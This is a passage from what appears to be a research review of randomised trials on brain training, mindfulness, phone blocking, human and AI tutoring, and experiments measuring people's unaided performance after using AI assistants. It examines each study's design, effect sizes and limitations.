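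Placebo effects can be large in studies of brain training. In a 2016 study, Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues recruited people with two flyers, only one of which promised that brain training would make them smarter. Both groups then did the same hour of training, but only the group promised a benefit improved on intelligence tests, by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points. An hour of exercises is very unlikely to do that, so the difference probably came from expectation or from the kind of person who answers such a flyer.

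Some narrow gains do last. The ACTIVE trial randomly assigned about 2,800 older Americans to training in memory, reasoning or processing speed, or to no training. The reasoning course taught people to find patterns in series of letters and numbers. Ten years later, those who took it were still slightly better at this than people with no training (d = 0.23). They also reported less difficulty with daily tasks such as managing money, but did no better when researchers tested them on such tasks.

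### Mindfulness

Mindfulness training has people focus on something simple, such as their breath, and return to it each time their mind wanders. This is closer to the skill of paying attention than remembering letters is. In 2013, Michael Mrazek and colleagues randomly assigned 48 students to two weeks of classes in either mindfulness or nutrition. Afterward, the mindfulness students' minds wandered less, and they did better on a reading test used for graduate school admission. But the study was small, and the researchers tested the students soon after the course.

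Larger reviews are less encouraging. Tim Whitfield and colleagues combined 45 randomised trials of mindfulness in 2022 and found a small average benefit for mental performance (g = 0.15). They found reliable gains in working memory and in executive function, which includes planning and resisting impulses, but not in attention. Mindfulness did better than doing nothing but not reliably better than other activities. It may still be worth doing for other reasons, such as reducing stress.

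### Taking the distraction away

Another approach is to remove interruptions rather than try to improve the person's abilities. Noah Castelo and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 467 people, published in 2025. An app blocked the internet on one group's phones for two weeks, but they could still call, text and go online on a computer. A comparison group kept mobile internet for those two weeks and had the block afterwards.

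The researchers measured attention with a task in which pictures of cities and mountains fade into one another, and people press a key for cities but not for mountains. Performance improved during the block by about as much as it usually declines over ten years of ageing. Mental health and well-being improved too, partly because people spent more time exercising, outdoors and with others.

The participants knew they were getting the treatment, so their expectations may have contributed to the results. Only about a quarter of them kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days, and milder limits may be easier to keep. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial in which some people gave up their phones and others used them an hour less each day. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down,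 though the trial measured well-being, not attention.

*Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* describes an experiment in which interruptions of 2.8 seconds increased people's errors on a task with steps in a fixed order. It also reports mixed evidence on whether a phone distracts people merely by being in the room. Notifications are a more promising target for intervention. In a 2019 trial by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues, people who received their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and productive than people who received them as usual. Those who received none felt more anxious.

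Removing distractions therefore looks more promising than brain-training exercises, though the comparison is indirect. These trials used different people and different tests, and the notification trial relied on self-reports. Brain training may improve only people's performance at the game they practiced. People who block their phones may be as distracted as ever once they unblock them, but they can keep the block, much as users of the one sec app keep their chosen delay.

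An assistant may therefore protect its user's attention better by reducing interruptions than by giving her exercises. This is an inference from research on phones, since none of these trials tested an assistant. If she agreed, the assistant could hold unimportant messages until lunch, keep its answers short when she is in the middle of a task, and save its suggestions until she finishes.

This complicates the case for prompts at the moment of decision, because a prompt is also an interruption. If a manager is deciding whether to hire an applicant, the assistant should prompt him when he asks it for help with the decision, not while he is reading the application.

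## Trials of human and AI tutoring

Tutors usually help one student learn one subject, which is a narrower aim than making someone more attentive or empathetic. Researchers have run hundreds of randomised trials of tutoring.

### Two sigmas

In 1984, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that tutored students did about two standard deviations better than students who learned the same material in an ordinary class. That would put the average tutored student ahead of about 98% of the class. The result became known as the two-sigma effect, after the Greek letter used for standard deviation. Bloom challenged researchers to achieve it without hiring a tutor for every child, and people who build AI tutors still quote him. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, for example, describes four AI tutors for pharmacy students. Active users of one tutor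 scored higher than non-users, but the difference could be due to chance.

Bloom relied mainly on experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, in which schoolchildren studied probability or cartography for three weeks. Unlike the ordinary class, the tutored children also took regular tests and went back over their mistakes until they reached a high mark. Another group did the same in a class of normal size, without tutors, and finished about one sigma ahead of the ordinary class. So perhaps half of Bloom's two-sigma effect came from testing and correction.

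Later reviews found smaller effects. Kurt VanLehn compared human tutors with tutoring software in 2011 and put the benefit of a human tutor at 0.79 standard deviations. He suggested that Bloom's tutors had done better partly because they required children to score 90% on a test before moving on, instead of 80%. In 2020, Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan combined 96 randomised trials of tutoring for schoolchildren and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. At that size, the average tutored child would do better than about 64% of untutored children.

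Even an effect of 0.37 may be too much to expect from a large programme. Matthew Kraft and colleagues reviewed 265 trials in 2024 and found that in large American programmes judged by standardised tests, the effects were a third to a half the size of the overall average. Small programmes can pick their tutors carefully and make sure that sessions take place. Tutoring is still one of the more effective things a school can do, but human tutors don't reach two sigmas, so falling short of that figure doesn't show that an AI tutor is worse than a human one.

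### How a tutor helps

Suppose a student has to solve 3(x − 4) = 18. She writes 3x − 4 = 18 and gets x = 7.33, but the right answer is 10. Someone who marks only the answer can tell her that it is wrong, while a tutor who looks at her working can also see that she multiplied the x by 3 but not the 4.

The tutor starts with the least help that might work, such as "Have another look at your first line," because if he wrote out the correct line, the student would only have to copy it. If that fails, he asks what the 3 outside the bracket applies to, and if she is still stuck, he shows her how to multiply it out. On the next problem he waits longer before stepping in, and after a few more he says nothing.

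David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term "scaffolding" for this kind of help in 1976, after watching a tutor teach small children to build a pyramid from wooden blocks. Wood later turned it into a rule that the tutor should give more help after a failure and less after a success.

VanLehn's review suggests that tutoring software is much more effective when it responds to each step of a student's solution than when it judges only the final answer. The effect size was 0.76 for step-by-step feedback, almost as large as for human tutors, and 0.31 for feedback on the answer alone. VanLehn also found that human tutors rarely work out exactly what a student has misunderstood, so their success may come more from getting students to persist and correct their own mistakes.

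Language models can respond to a student's working however she types it, but they don't always choose the right kind of help. Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford identified 11 strategies that teachers use when a student makes an error, including asking a question, giving a hint and explaining a concept. According to *LLM Support for Tutors*, a model did significantly better when an expert teacher chose the strategy for it.

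### Answers or hints

Good trials of AI tutors are scarce. In *The 50 Percent Problem*, Riley (2026) cites a Stanford survey of more than 800 studies of AI in education, only 20 of which could properly establish cause and effect. He adds that a journal has retracted a prominent review that reported very large benefits.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known good trial, which studied nearly a thousand students in about 50 maths classes at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without computers or notes.

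The researchers assigned each class to one of three ways of practising. One group had only textbooks and course notes. The second also had an open chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The third had a guided tutor that ran on the same model. The researchers gave this tutor the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told it to offer hints without revealing the answer. The table gives average scores out of 100, calculated from the estimates in the preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

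| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Open chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guided tutor | 65 | 32 |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guided tutor by 127%. But in the exam, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. That loss is about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly half the size of the gain that Nickow and his colleagues found from human tutoring. The guided tutor had no measurable effect on exam scores. The margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 2 marks, which is disappointing given how much the tutor raised practice scores.

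When the researchers asked the open chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But students did not do clearly worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where it made more logical errors, so Bastani and colleagues concluded that bad information was not the main cause. The students' most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?", and the researchers think students used it as a crutch.

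If they are right, better models won't solve the problem. Today's assistants get nearly all school maths right, which makes copying from them even more tempting. The practice problems also counted towards students' grades, which gave students a good reason to copy. Unlike the open chatbot, the guided tutor both gave hints and had the teachers' solutions, so the trial can't show how much each change helped.

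Students sometimes do better when help isn't held back. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students study for a test with prizes at stake. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after reading on their own, and some could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. To the researchers' surprise, students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

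The two trials' results may differ because their students were learning different things. Turkish students who copied a solution skipped practising the skills that the exam would test. People reading an unfamiliar textbook chapter need explanations, and the answers to their questions are part of what they are trying to learn. The trials also restricted the tutor differently. Fischer and colleagues made students wait to use it, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited what it would tell them.

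### Compared with what?

The most impressive result for an AI tutor comes from Harvard. In Kestin, Miller and colleagues' *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), 194 students on an introductory physics course took one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. Half had the AI lesson first, so the researchers could compare the methods on both topics. The median test score rose from about 2.75 before the lesson to 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class. Most students also finished the AI lesson in less time than the class took.

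The trial compared the AI tutor with a strong class. Students in the class worked on problems together and got feedback from the lecturer, which usually works better than ordinary lectures, and Miller told Harvard (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught". According to KQED, students did the same activities in both settings, and Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had planned to use in class. He also told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

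But the students with the tutor also worked alone and at their own speed, while a class has to move on when the lecturer does. A good workbook with the same notes might have produced some of the gain. The people who designed the tutor ran the trial, which covered just two lessons at one of the most selective universities in the world. Kestin and his colleagues recommend using a tutor like this to introduce new material, so that class time can go to harder problems and group work.

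In other trials, the comparison group had less to do. In 2024, a World Bank team ran an after-school programme in Nigeria in which pupils practised English with an AI assistant while teachers guided them. After six weeks, the pupils had gained about 0.3 standard deviations on the team's test. But the comparison group had no after-school programme, so the gain includes the effect of extra lessons and teacher attention. This limitation matters less to an education ministry deciding whether to pay for the programme than to someone asking what the AI contributed.

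The only published trial of ChatGPT's study mode, described in OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), has a similar limitation. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some used one of two versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. Others used Google Search and YouTube, with Google's AI summaries switched off. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics but did not do reliably better in neuroscience, where technical problems had cut into their study time.

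These results are encouraging, but nobody in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT. Students may have done better because study mode asks questions and gives hints, or just because an AI explains supply and demand faster than a search engine does. A third group with the ordinary version would have helped to show whether study mode teaches better, which is the most important question about this kind of product. OpenAI was still analysing the results when it announced them, and is now studying nearly 20,000 students in Estonia over several months.

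### With a teacher checking

Schools can also have a teacher review an AI tutor's messages before students see them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of this with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Eedi runs an online maths platform, and LearnLM was a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching. Pupils who got the first question in a unit wrong received a hint written in advance, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. In the supervised chats, LearnLM drafted each message, telling the pupil as little as possible, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

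| Help after a wrong answer | Right on second try | Right on first question of next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Pupils with human tutors scored 26 points higher than pupils given written hints when they tried the same question again, but less than 5 points higher on the next unit. The second try is easy to improve because the pupil has just spent several minutes discussing the question with someone who knows the answer. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next unit is uncertain, and the true difference could be anywhere from 12 points ahead to 1 point behind. The researchers put the chance that LearnLM was ahead at about 94%.

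The tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's drafts unchanged, and a later check found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. They most often edited drafts to stop the questions from going on too long. One tutor described LearnLM trying to "dig a little deeper" with a child who had already got the answer and wanted to leave. A model that withholds answers can evidently tire children even when it is right, and some of these children would probably have given up without a tutor to intervene. The trial therefore supports AI tutoring with a qualified teacher reading every message, which costs more than letting children use it alone.

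Wang and her colleagues tested an AI that helps the tutor rather than the student. In their trial of about 900 tutors and 1,800 students, some tutors had Tutor CoPilot, an assistant that suggested what to say next. Students whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and 9 points more likely if the tutor was one of the weaker ones. Tutors with the assistant also gave away the answer less often. The AI made people better at teaching, but the trial didn't test how they taught after losing access to it.

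### Tutors that students don't use

An AI tutor can't help students who don't use it. NSSA's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* describes a trial in which schools scheduled children for two half-hour sessions a week with an AI tutor. Almost half of the children assigned to work on their own never opened it, and the rest of that group averaged two to five minutes a week. Having a person supervise the sessions added only a few minutes.

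Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, has had similar trouble with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. According to LA School Report, Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low tested it over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Nearly all the students tried it, but the typical student wrote to it on only about a third of the days they practised. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a year, about as much as other studies have found for Khan Academy's exercises without the AI.

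Getting students to practise may therefore matter more than improving what the tutor says. In Chung, Zhang and colleagues' *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei spent five months learning to program in Python. They all used the same chatbot, which would not give an answer until they had made a serious effort. For half of them, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem, based partly on their conversations with the chatbot. The others worked through a fixed series from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI, apparently because they were more engaged in their practice. The Hechinger Report notes that beginners gained the most and that all the students had volunteered.

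Teachers can also choose the problems. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an AI maths tutor called Goblins that 6,000 children in Arizona could use on problems their teachers assigned. About half of them did at least two problems a week, an unusually high share for educational software. Those children scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar children who used it less or not at all. But the comparison wasn't randomised, so the children who used Goblins more may simply have been more willing to do maths.

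Use alone isn't enough either. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) gave econometrics students at a Chilean university an assistant built from their course materials. Before the midterm, he emailed a random third of them to encourage them to use it. More of them did, but their marks didn't improve. Before the final, he sent a random half three emails on how to learn from it, for example by asking for practice questions, working step by step and checking its answers. Their final marks were 0.21 standard deviations higher, and they were 12 percentage points more likely to pass. The gains came on questions that needed a written answer, not multiple-choice ones.

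This is a large effect for three emails, perhaps implausibly large. The emails increased the share of students who used the assistant like a tutor by only about 10 percentage points. If those students accounted for the whole effect, each would have had to improve by about 2 standard deviations, as much as the tutored children Bloom described. More likely, the advice also helped students who were already using the assistant well, or reminded everyone that practice questions are a good way to study. The advice is still worth trying elsewhere, because an assistant could easily give it to anyone who mentions an upcoming exam.

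### What the tutor displaces

The University of Maryland wanted to test an AI assistant before giving it to all 40,000 of its students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial in which 15 of 30 instructors were randomly chosen to add the assistant to their course websites in autumn 2025. The courses had 2,379 students in total. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college.

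The researchers suggest that the assistant displaced other ways of learning. Students who used it were more likely than those who didn't to report asking their instructors fewer questions. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. This displacement would be a serious loss even if every answer was correct, because a student who skips a discussion or a visit to the lecturer misses hearing questions she wouldn't have thought to ask.

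But hardly anyone used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who had the assistant ever opened it, and that about 40% of those did so only once. Across all the courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations. If the loss came entirely from the students who used the assistant, each of them would have had to lose

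0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

This would move an average student down to about the bottom 3% of the class, often after a single session. The effect is nearly as large as Bloom's two sigmas, but negative, and it is just as hard to believe.

So something else must explain most of the difference. An official assistant might have led students to use ChatGPT more freely, or led instructors to run their courses differently. Chance is also a plausible explanation. There were only 30 instructors, and they differ in how strictly they mark and how many online quizzes they set. A few strict markers among the 15 with the assistant could have lowered the average considerably. The estimate for grades across all courses was only weakly significant.

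The assistant also did little tutoring. It gave direct answers unless the instructor switched it to a mode that guided students towards them, and only two instructors ended the term with that mode on. Liu and colleagues say their findings don't apply to AI tutoring with more scaffolding. The trial is therefore a good reason for universities to test such tools before buying them for everybody, but it provides little evidence about whether a guided tutor works.

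### From one subject to reasoning in general

Almost all these trials tested students on the subject they had just been taught. In the Turkish trial, each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. The LearnLM Team describes success on the next unit as "knowledge transfer", but that unit was in the same maths course and built directly on the one before. The team warns that its results provide little evidence about history or literature, where a question may have several good answers and a model can't look up the mistake behind a wrong answer.

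None of these trials tested tutored students on unrelated problems months later, so we don't know whether tutoring improved their reasoning in general or just their maths. A student who spends a year with a tutor that makes her try first might start doing so elsewhere. She might read a rental agreement herself before asking an assistant about it, or look for the weak step in a politician's argument as she would in her algebra. But she might equally learn that maths is a subject where she has to struggle, and keep asking for instant answers about everything else.

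One experiment measured reasoning more directly, though it didn't test a tutor. In OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), more than 1,000 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy wrote marketing recommendations for the university's shop. Some had ChatGPT, some had first done an exercise in causal reasoning, some had both and some had neither. The exercise taught through a game, examples, questions and feedback, and had nothing to do with AI. Students with ChatGPT scored almost a point higher on a five-point scale. Those who had done the exercise scored no higher than those who hadn't, but they came up with a wider range of ideas and explained more clearly when their ideas might fail.

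## Experiments that take a general assistant away

Most people open an AI assistant to get a finished email or a working spreadsheet, not to learn. They use whichever general assistant they have. Researchers can find out how this affects people's own abilities by taking the assistant away.

### Ten minutes with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of these experiments, which involved 1,222 Americans working online. In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, ranging from 5/6 − 1/3 to (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). About half, chosen at random, had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared without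 warning, and everyone did the last three problems without it. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

People who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the control group. They also skipped 20% of them, compared with 11%. Liu and colleagues see skipping as a sign of reduced persistence, because there was no penalty for a wrong guess and anyone who skipped had chosen not to try. But there was no reward for a right answer either. People who had just lost the assistant may have skipped out of annoyance, and their persistence may have returned to normal by the next day.

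The first experiment also has a serious selection problem. To limit the study to people who could do basic fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with GPT-5, who could pass by copying its answers. If chance had spread weak participants evenly between the groups, about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group would have been excluded had they been controls. If all 44 failed every test problem, the other 141 averaged about 75%, much the same as the controls. That is the extreme case, but because it is possible, the first experiment can't show on its own that GPT-5 did any harm.

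The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this. Everyone first did three easy problems without AI, and the researchers dropped those who got none right. They excluded 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. The controls also had a sidebar, which showed the solutions to the three easy problems and disappeared when GPT-5 did, so both groups had something taken away.

The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the test problems and the controls 77% (d = −0.20). Each person had three test problems, so this is about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people in the AI group. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the controls 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The better experiment therefore supports the claim about performance but gives only weak support to the claim about persistence.

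In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test. One group had GPT-5 for the first five questions, and everyone did the last three alone. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and the controls 89%. Skipping rose from 1% to 8%, though here the researchers also counted answers made in under five seconds as skips, because nobody could have read the passage that quickly. The experiment was much smaller than the second, so the size of the effect is uncertain (d between −0.73 and −0.11).

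These results don't show that people lost an ability they already had. In the fraction experiments, the controls had just practised on 11 or 12 problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, while people who copied GPT-5's answers got almost no practice. None of the experiments had a group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated, so the results don't distinguish harm done by the assistant from missed practice.

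### Answers, hints and people who ignored it

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used GPT-5.

| Use of GPT-5 | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, who never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use GPT-5, so these results don't show that answers do harm and hints don't. Neither group in the last two rows used AI, yet people who had GPT-5 and ignored it scored 12 points higher than people who never had it, probably because they were keener or more careful to begin with. Less keen people would then be more likely to ask for answers, and they might have done badly on the test anyway. All four groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems, but that is weak evidence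 of how hard they would try on difficult ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using AI. Getting answers in seconds may change how long people think a problem should take, so that ordinary effort feels excessive. People who never struggle also don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either.

### When access to AI helped

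Contractor and Reyes also tested an ordinary assistant but got the opposite result. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a 500-word essay on the topic. Half the students could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab. The others could use the web and the college library.

On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who had access to AI scored 7 percentage points above the control group's 56%, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they scored 4 points above the control group's 50%, or 0.21 standard deviations. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The students also wrote a second essay without AI, and graders rated the AI group's essays 0.24 standard deviations higher, though this result is about as uncertain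 as the one-week test result.

The later results are smaller but more reliable in one respect, because nobody broke the rules on the test a week later. On the first test, students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules, and the share who admitted it was about 10 percentage points higher than among other students. Excluding the rule-breakers cuts the gain on that test to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identify them.

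Both groups spent about the same time on the assignment, so the AI group didn't do better by working longer. The AI group spent slightly less of that time writing and slightly more reading and searching. Chat records show that 56% of students with access asked ChatGPT to explain something, while 29% had it draft text.

A research assistant read the conversations and sorted the students who had used ChatGPT by how they had used it. About 61% had worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, 9% had made it do the work, and most of the others had done both. The 9%, probably only six or seven students, handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's. A week later their unaided essays were slightly worse than the control group's, while students who had used ChatGPT as a tutor were still 0.24 standard deviations ahead on the test. The 9% are far too few students to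 draw conclusions from, and they too had chosen how to use ChatGPT.

There is better evidence that the way people use AI makes a difference. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers gave learners the same AI but randomly steered some of them towards using it to learn, for example with written advice or a fixed sequence of prompts. Later test scores rose in four of the six, including the Turkish trial comparing hints with open answers. In one of the other two, students learned no more from a guided tutor than from ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

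Students who hadn't used AI on the assignment thought it would have raised their score on the second test by about 25 points, over six times the actual gain. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was nearly right. A student deciding whether to let ChatGPT help her revise may therefore expect a much larger benefit than she'll get.

### Learning on the job

Employees often have to learn a tool while using it to finish a task. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this situation with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, an add-on for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

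In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The difference is large (d = 0.74), though with 26 people in each group its exact size is uncertain. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saving was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The gap in scores was widest on finding errors in code, which the people without AI had practised because they ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them. Anthropic makes an assistant that programmers use heavily, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

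Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What people did | People | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% |
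| Kept asking it to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% |

The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as people without AI, and they were also the second-fastest group. This is encouraging, but two people are too few to show that 86% is typical. How people used AI may also have depended on how hard they found the task. The four who kept asking for repairs took longest and scored lowest, perhaps because they had found Trio hardest from the start.

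Consultants did much better work with ChatGPT in an experiment by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues (*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*). The researchers picked two 90-minute data science tasks that ChatGPT could help with but couldn't solve by itself, and gave them to staff at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom couldn't program. One group had ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in how to use it. The other had 20 minutes of training in Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

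The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction. Afterwards, both groups answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the ChatGPT group knew more. They compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps people lift heavy things only while they are wearing it. The ChatGPT group was also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, although they had just spent hours using it.

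The consultants with ChatGPT completed far more of the work and apparently knew no more afterwards than those without it, but Wiles and colleagues don't report that they knew less. This is possibly because the group without ChatGPT learned little too. Nearly all of Shen and Tamkin's programmers could finish the job without AI, and learned by doing so, whereas a consultant who can't program may get stuck and learn nothing. Dropout also makes the comparison less certain. The experiment involved 986 consultants, but the headline sample is 573, and only 487 submitted work for scoring.

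### Two studies that never took the assistant away

Two much-discussed experiments from the summer of 2026 seem to bear on the same question, but neither tested AI users without AI.

The first is the marketing experiment at Bocconi University, which combined access to ChatGPT with an exercise in causal reasoning. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include OpenAI researchers, reports that among the 1,053 students, ChatGPT raised the average mark from about 2.1 to 2.9 out of 5, partly by making recommendations more coherent and adding more ideas. The exercise didn't raise marks, but it made students more likely to explain why an idea would work (by 0.55 standard deviations) and when it might fail (by 0.85). The graders, who followed a marketing rubric, if anything marked such explanations down.

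Students who had ChatGPT wrote their recommendations with it open, and nobody asked them to write another without it. OpenAI says AI helped students "close an expertise gap", but the experiment showed only that their texts closed the gap with the experts' texts. Asirvatham and colleagues say more carefully that they can't tell whether students learned anything from ChatGPT or just got better output from it.

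The trial did measure how students reasoned without ChatGPT after doing the exercise, which gives some evidence that people can learn to reason about causes in a single session. The exercise used policies in an imaginary city and the task was about a university shop, so the students had to apply the lesson to a new subject. But they did so within the hour, with instructions to remember the skills from the exercise, and an AI scored their reasoning on the same qualities the exercise had taught. The most useful finding may be that students who had both the exercise and ChatGPT kept using what they had learned, with a reminder, even though they could have left the thinking to ChatGPT.

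The other study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), describes five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Citing this paper, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that access to AI cut people's willingness to say "I don't know" from 44% to 3%.

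The researchers made the AI's advice wrong on purpose by choosing details that a fairly weak model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In the 310-person experiment that produced the 44% and 3% figures, anyone who asked for advice saw one of three incorrect answers the model had given earlier. The rise in confidence from 30% to 76% that Constantin also reports comes from a different experiment, in which "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%.

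Marcoccia and colleagues used wrong advice because, if the AI had usually been right, it would have been sensible for people to answer more often, and their doing so would have shown nothing about their judgement. With wrong advice, people answered more questions but got fewer right (9% against 28%, when they weren't paid for accuracy), so some of them must have given up correct answers of their own.

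But people didn't know the advice was bad, and most had some reason to expect a computer to know about films. In later experiments, the researchers paid 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". Someone who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time expects to gain 6 cents by repeating its answer:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6

Answering is then the rational choice, and her mistake is the 80% estimate. Even so, payment had some effect. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes at every question, those with AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%, and got slightly more answers right. People without AI said it 41% of the time. When the AI's advice appeared without being requested, as Google's search summaries do, people again almost never said "I don't know".

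This finding is about how people perform while they have an assistant. It suggests that they are bad at noticing when neither they nor the assistant knows the answer, which is worrying for anyone who hopes users will catch its errors. It doesn't show that they become worse at admitting ignorance once the assistant is gone. Marcoccia and colleagues themselves conclude that AI changed people's willingness to hold back, not their capacity.

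### Why the results differ

The table shows how having had AI affected people's later unaided scores in the experiments that took it away. It leaves out the first fraction experiment because of its selection problem.

| Experiment | What the test covered | When | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | More fraction problems | Immediately | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | More reading questions | Immediately | −0.42 |
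| Shen and Tamkin | Ideas behind a new coding tool | Immediately | −0.74 |
| Wiles and colleagues | Technical questions on similar topics | After the tasks | No evidence of a gain |
| Contractor and Reyes | Facts and ideas about a new topic | Immediately | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes | The same topic | A week later | +0.21 |

The task probably explains much of this, as it may have in the tutoring trials. Someone who copies answers to fraction problems misses the practice, but a student new to carbon capture can let the assistant do some of the writing and still learn the facts on the test. The woman with the screening result could lose or gain in the same way, depending on whether she asks only for her chance of being ill or also asks why it is so low.

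Participants' goals matter too. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. Shen and Tamkin told programmers about the quiz but asked them to work as fast as possible, for a flat fee. Liu and colleagues also paid a flat fee, and didn't warn participants that they would lose access to GPT-5. People ask for explanations when they want to learn, but for answers when they want to finish. Most office work is closer to the second situation, so the Middlebury result may be too optimistic a guide to it.

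The comparison groups also had different alternatives to an assistant. Liu and colleagues' controls got immediate corrections on exactly the skill the test measured, which is about the best kind of practice there is. The Middlebury controls had to work through web pages and an introductory text on their own, which is much easier for an assistant to improve on.

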